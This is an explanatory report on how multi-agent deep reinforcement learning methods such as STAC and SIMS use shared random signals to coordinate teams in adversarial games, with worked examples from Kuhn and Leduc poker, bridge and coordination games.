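# How multi-agent deep reinforcement learning coordinates a team with private information, and why it relies on perfect recall

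## What problem does a team with private information face?

In an adversarial team game, players who share one payoff face an opponent, or an opposing team, who wins exactly what they lose. The team members act separately, and each may know something the others do not. Game theorists have studied such games since the 1990s, first those where everybody chooses a strategy once and at the same time, and later those that unfold move by move. Since 2019, a group at the Politecnico di Milano has applied deep reinforcement learning to these sequential games, so that neural networks find the team's strategy by trial and error. The group's two main methods are Soft Team Actor-Critic (STAC), introduced in *Coordination in Adversarial Sequential Team Games via Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Celli, Bongo and colleagues, 2019), and Signal Mediated Strategies (SIMS), introduced in *Multi-Agent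 Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies* (Cacciamani, Celli and colleagues, 2021).

Both papers use card games as examples. In bridge, one player, the declarer, tries to win a promised number of tricks against two defenders. The declarer's partner lays their cards face up on the table, and the declarer plays both hands. Each defender sees their own thirteen cards and the exposed hand but not the other defender's cards, although the defenders win or lose together. The other example is a poker game where two players have secretly agreed to split their winnings, but neither can see the other's cards.

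### The game as a tree

A game tree represents every way a game can unfold. It starts from one position, branches once for every possible action, and ends in leaves that carry the payoffs. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the current form of the definition, in which an extra player, called Nature or chance, makes the random moves, such as shuffling and dealing, with fixed and known probabilities.

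Kuhn poker is a toy version of poker with one card per player and at most one bet per hand, so its game tree is small enough to count by hand. *Enhanced Equilibria-Solving via Private Information Pre-Branch Structure in Adversarial Team Games* (2024) uses a three-player version in which Player 1 is the opponent and Players 2 and 3 are the team. Everyone puts one chip in the pot and receives a card. The players then check or bet in turn, and once somebody bets, the other two must call or fold. With a four-card deck of jack, queen, king and ace, the cards can be dealt in 24 ways. Each deal leads to 12 positions where a player has to act and 13 where the hand ends, so the whole tree has 288 decision points and 312 leaves.

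No player can tell all these positions apart. If Player 1 checks and Player 2 holds the king, six deals fit what Player 2 has seen. The king is Player 2's private information, and the check is a public action because everyone sees it. The six possible positions form one information set, a set of positions that the player to move cannot distinguish, so Player 2 must behave the same way in all six. The 288 positions fall into 48 information sets.

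Celli and colleagues point out that information sets have two causes. The environment may give a player something private, such as a card, or a player may be unable to see what another player did. In poker betting and bridge card play, only the cards are hidden, because every bet and every played card is public. When two guards choose their posts at the same moment, out of each other's sight, only their actions are hidden. The guarantee behind SIMS depends on this difference.

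The payoffs are zero-sum, so the team loses whatever the opponent gains. If all three players check and Player 1 shows the ace, Player 1 wins two chips and each teammate loses one. If Player 3 has the best card, Player 3 wins two chips and Player 2 loses one, so the team wins one chip. Chips that pass between teammates cancel out, so colluders can make bets that would be foolish for either of them alone.

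Winning against a particular opponent is weak evidence that a strategy is good, and researchers in this field rely on exploitability instead. It measures how much worse a strategy does against an opponent who plays the best possible reply than an equilibrium strategy would do. In rock-paper-scissors the equilibrium strategy plays each move a third of the time and breaks even against anybody. Take a player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and ties the rest, so the exploitability is a quarter of a point per round. Celli and colleagues score a full set of strategies π, one per player, in a related way. For each player *i* they compute

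e_i(π) = (the most *i* could earn by changing strategy while the others keep theirs) − (what *i* earns under π)

and average the results over the players. The average is zero exactly when no player can gain by deviating, and that condition defines a Nash equilibrium.

### What the team may say, and when

How well a team can do depends heavily on when its members can talk. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2017) distinguishes three cases for communication.

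If team members can talk freely during play, they can report everything they see to a mediator who tells each of them what to do, so the team can act as one player. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) states that, with enough communication, the team earns what a single player would earn in a two-player zero-sum game. Poker cheats try to share information in this way. In *31 Defendants, Including Members and Associates of Organized Crime Families*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, alleged in October 2025 that rigged shuffling machines had worked out who would win each hand, and that one player at the table had passed this on to accomplices by touching certain chips. One defendant, the former basketball player Damon Jones, admitted in April 2026 to having been a member of such teams, according to the same office's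 *Former National Basketball Association Player and Coach Damon Jones Pleads Guilty*. In *Quantifying the Benefit of Card Sharing in Poker*, Groen (2025) modelled players of Pot Limit Omaha, a poker variant, who secretly showed each other their cards, and found that they gained significant advantages.

At the other extreme, the members have no agreement. Celli and Gatti give the example of security agencies that guard the same site but cannot share information for organisational reasons. Each member can still randomise, but only privately.

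STAC and SIMS belong to the regime in between, where team members can make agreements only before play. They can discuss every situation in advance, write down several complete plans, and secretly draw one at random just before the game. This is a coordinated strategy, and the equilibrium in which the team does this as well as possible is TMECor, the team-maxmin equilibrium with correlation. Once play starts, the members can communicate only through their public actions.

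Those actions can still carry messages. A defender who follows suit with a needlessly high card may be signaling, by prior agreement, that they like that suit. But the declarer sees the same card, so the message may help the declarer as well as the partner.

Celli and Gatti prove that the team's equilibrium payoff with free talk is at least as high as with agreement before play only, which in turn is at least as high as with no agreement. Suppose the opponent picks one of *m* options, and one teammate sees the choice but cannot act, while the other must guess it. The team always wins with free talk, but wins only one time in *m* with agreement before play only, because the teammate who knows the choice has no way to signal it. In games built like this one, the ratio between the two payoffs can grow as fast as the square root of the number of leaves. These are worst cases, and Celli and Gatti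 found that the loss from not talking during play was extremely small on randomly generated games. However, the equilibrium is much harder to compute without talk during play. With free talk, an algorithm can find it in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the game. With agreement before play only, the problem is NP-hard, so no such algorithm exists unless a widely held conjecture is wrong.

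Bridge fits the middle regime well, with some exceptions. Law 73 of duplicate bridge (*Communication, Tempo and Deception*, published by PZBS, the Polish bridge federation) lets partners communicate only through their calls and plays, not through emphasis or hesitation. Law 40 (*Partnership Understandings*, also from PZBS) lets partners agree on their methods in advance but requires them to make those methods available to the opponents. This disclosure doesn't hurt the team in the game-theoretic model, where the opponent may know the team's strategy but not the result of its secret draw. The American league, ACBL, is stricter. Its *Convention Charts* (2025) never allow "encrypted signals", in which the ordering of the cards depends on something only the defenders know. ACBL would therefore prohibit two defenders from tossing a secret coin before the deal to decide whether a high card means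 yes or no, although the model allows it.

Poker colluders are willing to cheat, but they have to avoid detection. The Gambling Commission's *RTS 11*, a technical standard for online gambling in Britain, requires operators to take measures against collusion, and its guidance mentions suspicious patterns of play and players who frequently share tables. If a team exchanges no messages during a hand, investigators have only the betting to examine.

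### How a learner improves by playing

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that turns what a player has observed so far into probabilities over the available actions. For example, one line of a policy for Kuhn poker might be "with the king, after a check, bet 30 per cent of the time." Game theorists call a policy a behavioural strategy, meaning one that randomises separately at each information set. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network stores the policy.

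A *value function* estimates how much a player can expect to earn from a given point if play continues under the current policy. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes how actor-critic methods combine the two. The *actor* is the policy network and the *critic* is the value network. After each action *a*, taken at a history *h* of observations and past moves, the algorithm computes

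δ = r + V(h′) − V(h),

where *r* is any reward received at that step, V is the critic's estimate and h′ is the history after the action. (Amato's version also discounts later rewards, which matters little in a short card game.) It then shifts the actor's parameters so as to make *a* more likely if δ is positive and less likely if δ is negative. Suppose the critic's estimate for Player 2 is −0.5 chips before a call and +0.2 after it, and no chips have yet changed hands. Then δ is 0.7, and the actor will call a little more often in that spot.

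Many algorithms store past moves and outcomes in a *replay buffer* and train on random samples from it. This lets them reuse each game many times and makes training more stable. The games often come from *self-play*, which SIMS uses to fill its buffer. In self-play, the team's policies and the opponent's policies play against each other and improve together.

Most of the literature on learning in teams leaves out the opponent. A purely cooperative team always has an optimal policy that involves no randomness, as Amato notes. This guarantee no longer holds against an opponent who adapts. If two colluding poker players always bluff with the jack, for example, an opponent will soon learn to call. The team therefore usually has to be unpredictable to the opponent while its members remain predictable to each other.

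### What "without prior knowledge" means

Celli and colleagues describe STAC as needing no prior domain knowledge, meaning mainly that no expert has to simplify the game first. Earlier algorithms for team games worked on a written-out game tree, and the largest games they had solved had around 800 information sets per player, compared with 16 in the Kuhn game above. For much bigger games, researchers first shrank the game by treating similar situations as identical, for instance by grouping poker hands of about equal strength. Celli and colleagues object that such groupings require expert knowledge of the particular game and do not carry over to new ones.

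STAC and SIMS learn from games they sample using a simulator that deals the cards, accepts actions, and returns observations and payoffs, so they don't need the tree or the groupings. The simulator still contains the rules, and the designers still decide how to encode an observation and how large to make the networks. Calculating exact exploitability requires finding the opponent's best possible reply, which normally means searching the tree, so a method can learn without the tree in a game where nobody can check precisely how well it has learned.

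### Shown in training, hidden in play

A simulator has every player's cards in memory, and designers can use them during training. In *centralised training with decentralised execution*, the algorithm may use extra information while it learns, but each finished policy must run on what its own player can observe. The extra information can be the true state of the game, the other members' policies or a joint estimate of value. In *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), Amato traces the idea to work on team decisions in the 1950s and says that, to his knowledge, nobody has defined it formally.

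In STAC, the critic receives the private information of both team members, which in bridge means both defenders' hands. Each actor sees only its own hand, and the critic is used only in training, so the finished team breaks no rule. SIMS, by Cacciamani and colleagues, goes further. It lets the members share their private information while they generate the experience, so that the team plays like a single player with perfect recall, meaning one who never forgets anything. It then deletes the extra information from the records before the final policies learn from them.

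Team members can be shown all private information during training, but not during play. Deleting a teammate's card from the training records is easy, but playing well without it may be hard. In the Kuhn game, a Player 2 who holds the king and sees Player 3's jack has only two possible deals to consider, because the opponent must hold the queen or the ace. Without seeing the jack, Player 2 has six. The best action when there are two possible deals may depend on the jack, and a policy that sees only the king cannot reproduce that choice.

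## Why can players who randomise separately not reach the team's best result?

A team can fall short of its best result even when no cards are dealt. Both Celli et al. and Cacciamani et al. show this with a small coordination game. An opponent secretly chooses left or right. Two teammates, T1 and T2, then each choose left or right without seeing anyone else's choice. The team earns K (say, 100 chips) if both teammates match the opponent, and nothing otherwise.

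If the teammates always went left, the opponent would always go right, so they have to randomise. Suppose T1 goes left with probability x and T2 with probability y, each tossing a private coin. The team then earns Kxy on average when the opponent goes left, and K(1−x)(1−y) when the opponent goes right. An opponent who knows x and y will pick whichever is smaller. Two fair coins make both equal to K/4, and no other pair of coins guarantees more. This follows because the average of two numbers is never below the square root of their product, so

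√(xy) + √((1−x)(1−y)) ≤ (x+y)/2 + (2−x−y)/2 = 1.

To guarantee a fraction v of K, the team needs both xy and (1−x)(1−y) to be at least v. Then 2√v ≤ 1, so v is at most 1/4.

If the teammates toss one coin together before the game, out of the opponent's sight, they can both go left on heads and both go right on tails. They then match the opponent half the time whatever the opponent does, so they earn K/2 on average. They cannot do better, because an opponent who tosses a fair coin will escape them at least half the time.

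With separate fair coins, half of the team's plays are (left, right) or (right, left), which can never win. The teammates could avoid these only if x(1−y) and (1−x)y were both zero, so both would always go left or both would always go right, and the opponent could predict their play. When teammates randomise separately, any randomness that hides a player's move from the opponent also hides it from the partner. Larger neural networks would not help, because the same inequality holds for any two networks that sample their actions independently.

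The team doesn't need to meet just before play to make the shared draw. Farina notes in *Correlated strategies and team coordination* (2021) that the members could pick the same plan without any contact if they all seeded a random number generator from a common clock.

### When one side pays more

Cacciamani and colleagues ran their experiments on a harder version, in which the team scores K for matching on the left and only K/2 for matching on the right. If the teammates randomise separately, they need xy ≥ v and (1−x)(1−y) ≥ 2v. The same inequality gives √v + √(2v) ≤ 1, so v is at most 1/(1+√2)², or about 0.17. The teammates reach this when each goes left with probability about 0.41.

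With a shared random draw, the teammates can both go left with probability p and both go right otherwise. The team then earns Kp on average against an opponent on the left and K(1−p)/2 against one on the right. These are equal at p = 1/3, where the team earns K/3, nearly twice as much as with separate coins. The team goes right two thirds of the time, although right pays less, because if it went right less often the opponent would hide there. A fair shared coin would guarantee only K/4. The teammates therefore need the correct odds as well as a shared draw, which makes this version a better test of a learning algorithm.

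### How much separate randomising can cost

Celli and Gatti extend the coordination game to n players, one of them the opponent, with m options each. Teammates who randomise separately win with probability 1/mⁿ⁻¹, while teammates who share a random draw win with probability 1/m. With four teammates and two options, the probabilities are 1/16 and 1/2. Sharing a draw therefore multiplies the team's chance of winning by mⁿ⁻², the largest possible ratio in any game where all players move at once. That bound comes from *Team–maxmin equilibrium* (2016), a study of how much teams lose when they cannot correlate their choices.

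So the coordination game is a worst case. On randomly generated sequential games, Celli and Gatti found that the loss hardly grew with the size of the tree. Poker seems to lie between the two. In 2018 Farina, Celli and colleagues reported in *Ex ante coordination in team games* that colluders earned a substantially higher payoff by coordinating before play than by randomising separately.

A shared draw can also hide a message. In an example from Carminati and colleagues, one teammate privately sees a random bit, 0 or 1, and then publicly announces a bit. The partner and the opponent each guess the original bit, and the team wins if only the partner is right. If the teammates randomise separately, the opponent learns whatever the partner learns from the announcement, and the team wins a quarter of the time. If they have secretly tossed a coin to decide whether the announcement will be true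 or false, the partner always guesses correctly, the opponent learns nothing, and the team wins half the time. The American bridge league prohibits this kind of encrypted signal.

### Joint plans and three kinds of equilibrium

A joint plan fixes one action for every information set of every team member. The coordination game has four joint plans, (L,L), (L,R), (R,L) and (R,R). Players who flip private coins use behavioural strategies. A shared coin gives them a coordinated strategy, which is a probability distribution over joint plans.

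In a TMECor, the team uses the coordinated strategy μ_T that solves

max over μ_T, min over μ_O, of Σ_z u(z) · c(z) · P_T(z) · P_O(z).

The sum runs over the leaves z of the game tree, and u(z) is the team's payoff at z. The factor c(z) is the probability that the chance moves, such as the deal, go the way that leads to z. P_T(z) is the total probability that μ_T gives to joint plans in which both teammates choose the moves that lead to z, and P_O(z) is the same quantity for the opponent's strategy μ_O. The product of these three probabilities is the chance that the game ends at z, so the sum is the team's average payoff. The team chooses the μ_T that makes this average as large as possible when the opponent responds with the μ_O that makes it smallest. In the unbalanced coordination game, only two of the eight leaves have a nonzero payoff, and the solution gives probability 1/3 to (L,L)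 and 2/3 to (R,R).

If the teammates have no shared randomness, P_T(z) has to be a product of two separate probabilities, one for each teammate. The best the team can then do is the team-maxmin equilibrium, which *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) introduced. Its value in the balanced game is K/4. Farina points out that the word "equilibrium" needs some care here, because the result depends on who commits first. If the opponent had to announce a strategy before the team chose, its best choice would be to flip a fair coin, and the teammates could both go left and earn K/2. With coordinated strategies, the value is K/2 in either order.

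An ordinary Nash equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and this can leave a team much worse off. Suppose that the opponent always goes left and both teammates always go right, so the team earns nothing. If either teammate switches to left alone, the team still earns nothing. The opponent is losing nothing, so it has no reason to switch either. This is a Nash equilibrium worth zero, although the teammates would earn K if they switched together. An algorithm that improves one policy at a time can get stuck there.

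According to *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games*, von Stengel and Koller showed that no Nash equilibrium gives the team more than the team-maxmin equilibrium does. In the balanced game, the team therefore gets at most K/4 from any Nash equilibrium, and it gets nothing from at least one.

This affects how researchers should measure exploitability. Adding up what each player could gain by deviating alone gives zero for the stuck team. In defining TMECor, Celli and colleagues treat the team as a single deviating player and measure how much it could gain by switching to any other joint plan. By that measure, the stuck team could gain K.

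### How many joint plans there are

In the four-card Kuhn game from the previous section, each player has 16 information sets with two actions at each. The two teammates therefore have 32 information sets and 2³², or about 4.3 billion, joint plans. Many of these are duplicates that differ only in situations the plan itself rules out. If Player 2 always bets the king after a check, for example, it doesn't matter how Player 2 would have answered a later bet with that king. Removing these duplicates leaves 160 combinations for each card and 160⁴, or about 655 million, in all. A fifth card would multiply the total by 160.

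Leduc poker, a slightly larger test game, has two betting rounds and one shared card. With a 12-card deck, the two teammates have 800 information sets with two actions each, which gives about 10²⁴⁰ joint plans before removing duplicates. Celli and Gatti tried listing every plan on random three-player games. The method failed to finish within an hour on game trees six moves deep, which have at most 64 leaves, and some of these games needed more than 70 gigabytes of memory.

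Farina and colleagues show that the team can achieve the same results by drawing from pairs of randomised policies as by drawing from fixed plans. A shared signal can therefore coordinate neural networks, which are already randomised policies.

### Adding one plan at a time

The team needs very few of its many joint plans. Celli and Gatti prove that there is always a TMECor that uses no more joint plans than the opponent has sequences, where a sequence is a record of the opponent's own decisions so far. In four-card Kuhn poker, 33 plans are enough, but finding the right ones is difficult.

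Their method, column generation, builds up a short list of plans. On the unbalanced coordination game it works like this:

1. The algorithm starts with an opponent who goes left or right with equal probability. The best joint plan against this opponent is (L,L), which earns K/2, while (R,R) earns K/4. It puts (L,L) on the list.
2. It solves the game in which the team may use only listed plans. The opponent now simply goes right. The best joint plan against that is (R,R), which joins the list.
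3. It solves the game again with both plans. The team plays (L,L) with probability 1/3 and (R,R) with probability 2/3, and the opponent goes left a third of the time.
4. No joint plan earns more than K/3 against this opponent, so the algorithm stops with a TMECor.

Solving the game for a short list is easy, but finding the best joint plan is itself NP-hard. Celli and Gatti write this search as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. The program has one such variable for every leaf, equal to 1 if both teammates' plans lead there. With it, they solved random three-player games with more than 2,000 leaves in under an hour.

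Farina and colleagues adapted fictitious play, an older method in which each side repeatedly finds its best reply to the average of the other side's past play. In a two-player zero-sum game where both players have perfect recall, the averages converge to an equilibrium. To get such a game, they add an opening move in which the team secretly picks a complete plan for one teammate. The other teammate then plays knowing that plan. The new game would contain one copy of the original for every plan of the first teammate, so their algorithm, Fictitious Team Play, never writes it out in full. It finds the team's best reply with integer programs on the original game tree, adds that reply to the average, and repeats.

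Column generation was faster on Kuhn poker with five cards, finishing in about two minutes, while Fictitious Team Play took nine minutes to get within 0.5% of the payoff range. With seven cards, Fictitious Team Play was faster, taking 24 minutes compared with nearly three hours for column generation. On Leduc poker, column generation ran out of its 40 gigabytes of memory. Fictitious Team Play came within 10% on the 12-card version after one second and within 1% after almost seven hours, but did not reach 0.5% in a day.

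Even a 1% error is large here, because payoffs in this game span 21 chips. It amounts to 0.21 chips a hand, which is more than the game is worth to the team. With the third player as the opponent, the team lost about 0.02 chips a hand using the strategies Farina and colleagues had after 1,000 rounds. Carminati and colleagues later put the true value at a gain of 0.107 chips a hand.

The 12-card Leduc game is also the source of Celli and colleagues' figure of about 800 information sets per player for the largest games solved by 2019. The correct number is probably half that. The table by Farina and colleagues lists 801 information sets and 401 sequences per player, but the headings look swapped, because a player with two actions at each information set has more sequences than information sets. Carminati and colleagues count 400 information sets per player.

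Later versions of column generation are much faster. The version in *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies* (2020) beat both earlier methods, and two or three well-chosen plans were nearly optimal. In the same month, *Computing Ex Ante Coordinated Team-Maxmin Equilibria in Zero-Sum Multiplayer Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, An and Černý, 2020) reported another version that was several orders of magnitude faster than its predecessors on large games.

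Carminati and colleagues ran a refined version in their 2026 comparison that solved 12-card Leduc poker to a tolerance of 0.0001 in six minutes. It took less than two seconds on 12-card Kuhn poker, whose tree has 33,001 positions, and over three hours on a version of liar's dice with 524,225. It failed to solve a Leduc game with 1.3 million positions and 99,168 team information sets within the six-hour limit. Their own method, which rewrites the team as a single player with perfect recall, solved that Leduc game in under a minute but ran out of memory on 12-card Kuhn poker.

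## How does a shared random signal let neural policies coordinate?

Column generation and Fictitious Team Play search the game tree for plans to add to the team's mix. STAC instead trains neural networks whose behaviour depends on a random signal that the team members see before the game but the opponent doesn't. The networks learn from sampled games how to act for each signal value.

If the signal has n equally likely values, the team plays towards a leaf z with total probability

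P_T(z) = (1/n) · Σ_k P_1(z | k) · P_2(z | k),

where P_1(z | k) is the probability that T1 makes its moves on the way to z after seeing value k, and P_2(z | k) is the same for T2. After seeing k the teammates randomise separately, so each term in the sum is a product of two probabilities. The sum as a whole usually isn't. In the balanced coordination game, a signal with two values can do the work of the shared coin. Gardiner, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate via Quantum Entanglement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that such averages, with any weights in place of 1/n, cover everything that players can do without communicating, unless they share entangled quantum systems.

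Lee, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation*, isolated the effect of the signal in a small test. Two actors had to imitate a central network that picked (−1, +1) half the time and (+1, −1) the other half. Actors with separate noise also produced (−1, −1) and (+1, +1), because neither had information about the other's choice. When the actors imitated the same network but received one shared random value, they kept to the two valid pairs.

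### How STAC turns a signal into two policies

STAC extends soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for a single learner that rewards randomness as well as payoff. SAC looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = Σ_t E[ r_t + α · H(π(· | s_t)) ],

where r_t is the reward at step t, s_t is the situation at that step, and H is the entropy of the action probabilities. Entropy is zero when a policy always picks the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. The temperature α sets how much an increase in randomness is worth in payoff. The bonus encourages exploration and makes the learner less likely to settle early on a poor strategy.

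Celli and colleagues give each team member its own actor, because the members see different things and move at different points in the game. The shared critic sees both members' private information and works in an easier game, where the team, treated as a single player, has perfect recall. This mismatch between critic and actors matters when teammates hold private cards.

STAC feeds the signal to hypernetworks, which are networks that output the weights of another network, rather than using the simplest method of appending the signal to a network's input. For each signal value, the hypernetworks produce the weights and biases of the layers that turn an actor's observation into action probabilities, so in effect each value has its own policy network. Both team members use the same signal hypernetworks, so an update that changes T1's behaviour on signal 1 tends to change T2's behaviour on signal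 1 as well. Celli and colleagues found this sharing fundamental to giving the signal a common meaning. The critic also takes parameters from a hypernetwork, but they kept the critic's encoding of the signal fixed because training it made the results worse and sometimes stopped STAC from converging.

Training repeats the following steps:

1. An imaginary player called the signaler draws a value ξ, with all values equally likely, and shows it to the team members. The value stays the same until the game ends.
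2. The actors play the game, each choosing actions from its own observation and ξ.
3. The algorithm stores every step in the replay buffer as a record of the situation, the action, the reward, the next situation and ξ.
4. It draws a training batch with the same number of records for each signal value.
5. It updates the critic, which consists of two networks Q₁ and Q₂ that score actions and a network V that scores situations. Leaving out discounting, the target for both Q networks is r + V̄(s′; ξ), where V̄ is a slowly changing copy of V. The target for V is the average of min(Q₁, Q₂) − α log π over the policy's own actions. Taking the smaller of two scores counteracts a tendency to overestimate.
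6. It updates the actors by moving each policy closer to probabilities proportional to exp(Q/α), so that actions with higher scores become more likely.

At the start of training, the signal has no meaning. Suppose the opponent in the balanced coordination game tosses a fair coin, and by chance both teammates go left 60 per cent of the time on signal 1. On that signal, a teammate who goes left earns the team an expected 0.6 × K/2 = 0.3K, while one who goes right earns it 0.2K. Training therefore makes each teammate go left more often, which increases the partner's payoff from going left. The same process can push both teammates right on signal 2, but nothing guarantees that the two signals lead to different sides. If both lead to left, the opponent moves right and the team has to start again.

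### What happened in the coordination game

Celli and colleagues scored each method by the team's average payoff against an opponent who plays the best possible reply. They set K to 100, so the team can guarantee 25 with separate coin flips and 50 with a shared one.

One baseline was Neural Fictitious Self-Play (NFSP), a deep-learning version of fictitious play. Each player trains one network to find the best reply to the others' average play and another to imitate the player's own past replies. The imitating network supplies the final strategy. Even when the teammates shared their payoffs equally, NFSP stayed close to 25.

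Multi-agent SAC, which is STAC without the signal, cycled during training. The teammates would settle on one side, the opponent would learn to avoid it, and the teammates would then move to the other side. The team needs both of these plans, but it used them one at a time, so the opponent could always adapt to the current one. A shared signal lets the team keep both in use at once.

STAC with two signals came close to 50. Its entropy bonus may account for some of the remaining gap, because the best strategy in this game is not random once the teammates have seen the signal. If each teammate departs from the agreed side 5 per cent of the time, the team's guarantee falls from 50 to about 45.

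In the unbalanced game, where one side is worth K and the other K/2, the team needs to play for them with probabilities of one third and two thirds, respectively. STAC's signals are equally likely, so two signals cannot produce these probabilities but three can. Celli and colleagues found that the teammates learned to play for K/2 on two of the three signals and for K on the third, which is the game's TMECor.

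### How many signals does a mix need?

In the unbalanced game, having the wrong number of signals lowers the payoff the team can guarantee. With two signals, the teammates can guarantee 25 by both going left on one and right on the other. If they instead both go right on one signal and randomize privately on the other, each going left with probability 0.73, they guarantee about 26.8, the most that two equally likely signals allow. Three signals guarantee the full 33.3, but four guarantee at most 29.3 and five at most 30.7. If the number of signals isn't a multiple of three, the odds are always slightly off, but with n signals the shortfall is less than K/n. A designer who doesn't know the right odds can therefore choose a large n, although each signal then gets a smaller share of the training data.

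Longer games can need many more signals. Suppose the teammates play the balanced game T times and everybody sees each round's choices. With only two signals, the opponent learns the signal from the first round and wins every later round. To earn K/2 in every round, the team must be equally likely to go left or right whatever has happened so far, so all 2^T sequences of sides must be equally likely. This takes at least 2^T signals, or 1,024 for ten rounds.

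Fresh randomness at every step would avoid this growth. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026), every agent draws a random number at each step and broadcasts it to the team, and the ranking of the numbers determines which teammates each agent's network attends to. The agents all run the same network. In a game that rewards two of them for choosing different actions, they succeeded every time, compared with about half the time for networks without random numbers. Broadcasting requires a private channel during play, which the teams in this report don't have, but teammates could agree on a long random string before the game and read a new part of it at each move. In the repeated game, a string of T bits replaces 2^T separate signals. STAC's fixed set of values isn't made of parts that agents can read one move at a time.

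*Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies* compares the best payoffs a team can reach when it may mix only one, two or three profiles, and finds that two or three well-chosen profiles are nearly optimal. In each profile, one teammate follows a fixed plan and the other may randomise.

| Game and seat of the opponent | 1 profile | 2 profiles | 3 profiles | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
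| Kuhn poker, 12 ranks, third | −0.0227 | −0.0153 | −0.0141 | −0.0140 |
| Leduc poker, 3 ranks, 1 raise, first | 0.1453 | 0.2246 | 0.2466 | 0.2765 |
| Leduc poker, 2 ranks, 2 raises, third | 0.2449 | 0.7037 | 0.7975 | 0.8359 |

Three profiles reach about 89 per cent of the best payoff in the three-rank Leduc game and 95 per cent in the two-rank one. Celli and Gatti's general bound for the three-rank game is much higher, at 457 plans. These payoffs probably overstate what STAC could achieve with three signals, because an integer program chose the profiles and could weight them unequally. STAC learns its policies by trial and error and needs extra signals to imitate unequal weights.

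### Why public actions help in poker

Celli and colleagues also tested STAC on three-player Leduc poker with a six-card deck (three ranks, two cards each) and bets of two chips in the first round and four in the second. The networks had three hidden layers of 128 units, compared with one layer of 64 in the coordination game.

In this game, policies without a signal already coordinated somewhat, because each player could condition on the betting so far. In a version of the balanced coordination game where the opponent has already chosen and T2 sees T1's choice before moving, T1 can toss a private coin and T2 can copy the result, so the team earns K/2 without any signal. A bet in poker works partly the same way. T2 cannot see T1's card but can see that T1 raised, and can fold a mediocre hand in response.

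The opponent also sees the raise, which limits what teammates can communicate through public actions. If the meaning of a raise depends on a secret signal, T2 can learn more from it than the opponent does, as in the earlier example where teammates secretly agreed whether an announcement would be true. This may be why signals also improved the results in Leduc. Celli and colleagues plot the improvement without stating its size, so this experiment gives much weaker evidence than the coordination games, where the exact optimum is known.

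### Rewarding the team for using the signal

STAC relies on its architecture to make agents use the signal. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2019) worked on a similar idea at the same time in *Signal Instructed Coordination in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, but added a reward for using the signal. They argue that without such a reward, agents may ignore the signal as noise.

The reward is based on the mutual information between the signal z and the team's joint action a in situation s,

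I(z; a | s) = H(a | s) − H(a | s, z).

This quantity is large when the team's action varies a lot overall but hardly varies once the signal z is fixed. An opponent who cannot see the signal then cannot predict the team, but the teammates can predict each other. Since the exact quantity is hard to compute, Chen and colleagues train an extra network to reconstruct the signal from the situation and the actors' last hidden layers. The reward grows as the reconstruction improves. They discard the extra network after training.

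The shared signal is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, which each actor receives as an extra input. The actors learn to divide the space of possible signals into regions, one for each joint action. The team takes each joint action as often as the signal falls in its region, so the designer doesn't have to choose the number of signals or their probabilities.

Chen and colleagues tested this on a game between two teams of two. Each player chooses one of two actions, and the pair of choices counts as rock, paper, scissors or a fourth move, the well, which loses to two of the other three. The best strategy is to play rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each and never play the well. Teammates who randomise separately cannot do this, because if their choices sometimes produce paper and sometimes scissors, they will also sometimes produce the well. Before training, each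 of the four moves came up about a quarter of the time. After training, the signal space had split into three regions of roughly equal size, and the well had almost disappeared.

The results were less clear in predator-prey, a simulated chase in two dimensions where predators score by colliding with prey. With two players on each side, the existing method MADDPG scored 3.07 as predator against MADDPG prey. The full method, which adds the signal and the reward, scored 3.32, and adding the signal alone gave 3.14. Chen and colleagues call the improvement significant, but the reported spread over ten random seeds was 0.47 for the full method and 0.65 for MADDPG. In a separate test of 10,000 games from one fixed starting position, the full method had 3,806 collisions, compared with 3,068.

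The mutual-information reward can also lead a team away from its best strategy. In the unbalanced coordination game, the optimal split of one third and two thirds carries 0.92 bits of information about the signal. An even split carries 1 bit, and using all four pairs equally often, including the two that never win, carries 2 bits. The weight on this reward therefore has to be small enough for the payoffs to dominate. When Cacciamani and colleagues ran MADDPG with this addition on unbalanced coordination games, it fell short of the TMECor. They suspect a different cause, that the team receives a positive payoff so rarely that the learning signal is too weak for methods of this type.

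Mutual information is also useful only as a measurement. In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021), learners who shared a resource received arbitrary side information, such as the time or date. The researchers measured the mutual information between this signal and each learner's actions to check whether the signal influenced them.

Chen and colleagues treat the opponents as part of the environment, so their method learns to do well against the opponents it meets in training rather than aiming for an equilibrium. They also prove that agents with a shared signal can match a central controller that chooses all their actions, but the proof assumes that every agent sees the full situation. T2 cannot learn which card T1 holds from a signal drawn before the deal.

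### What STAC leaves open

According to *Public Information Representation for Adversarial Team Games* (2022), STAC is not guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium. The convergence theory for SAC assumes a fixed environment, but in a team game each player's environment includes a partner and an opponent who are also learning. The evidence for STAC is therefore experimental. Celli and colleagues describe their experiments as preliminary, and the largest game they used was six-card Leduc.

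STAC also requires the number of signals to be fixed before training, and all signals must be equally likely. SIMS, a later method from the same group, learns the probabilities. Cacciamani and colleagues could therefore give it five signals in coordination games where two are enough, without first working out the right number. They also tested it on a patrolling game, where two guards must both stand at the site that the opponent attacks. Maps of the guards' movements showed that both had learned to associate any given signal with the same site.

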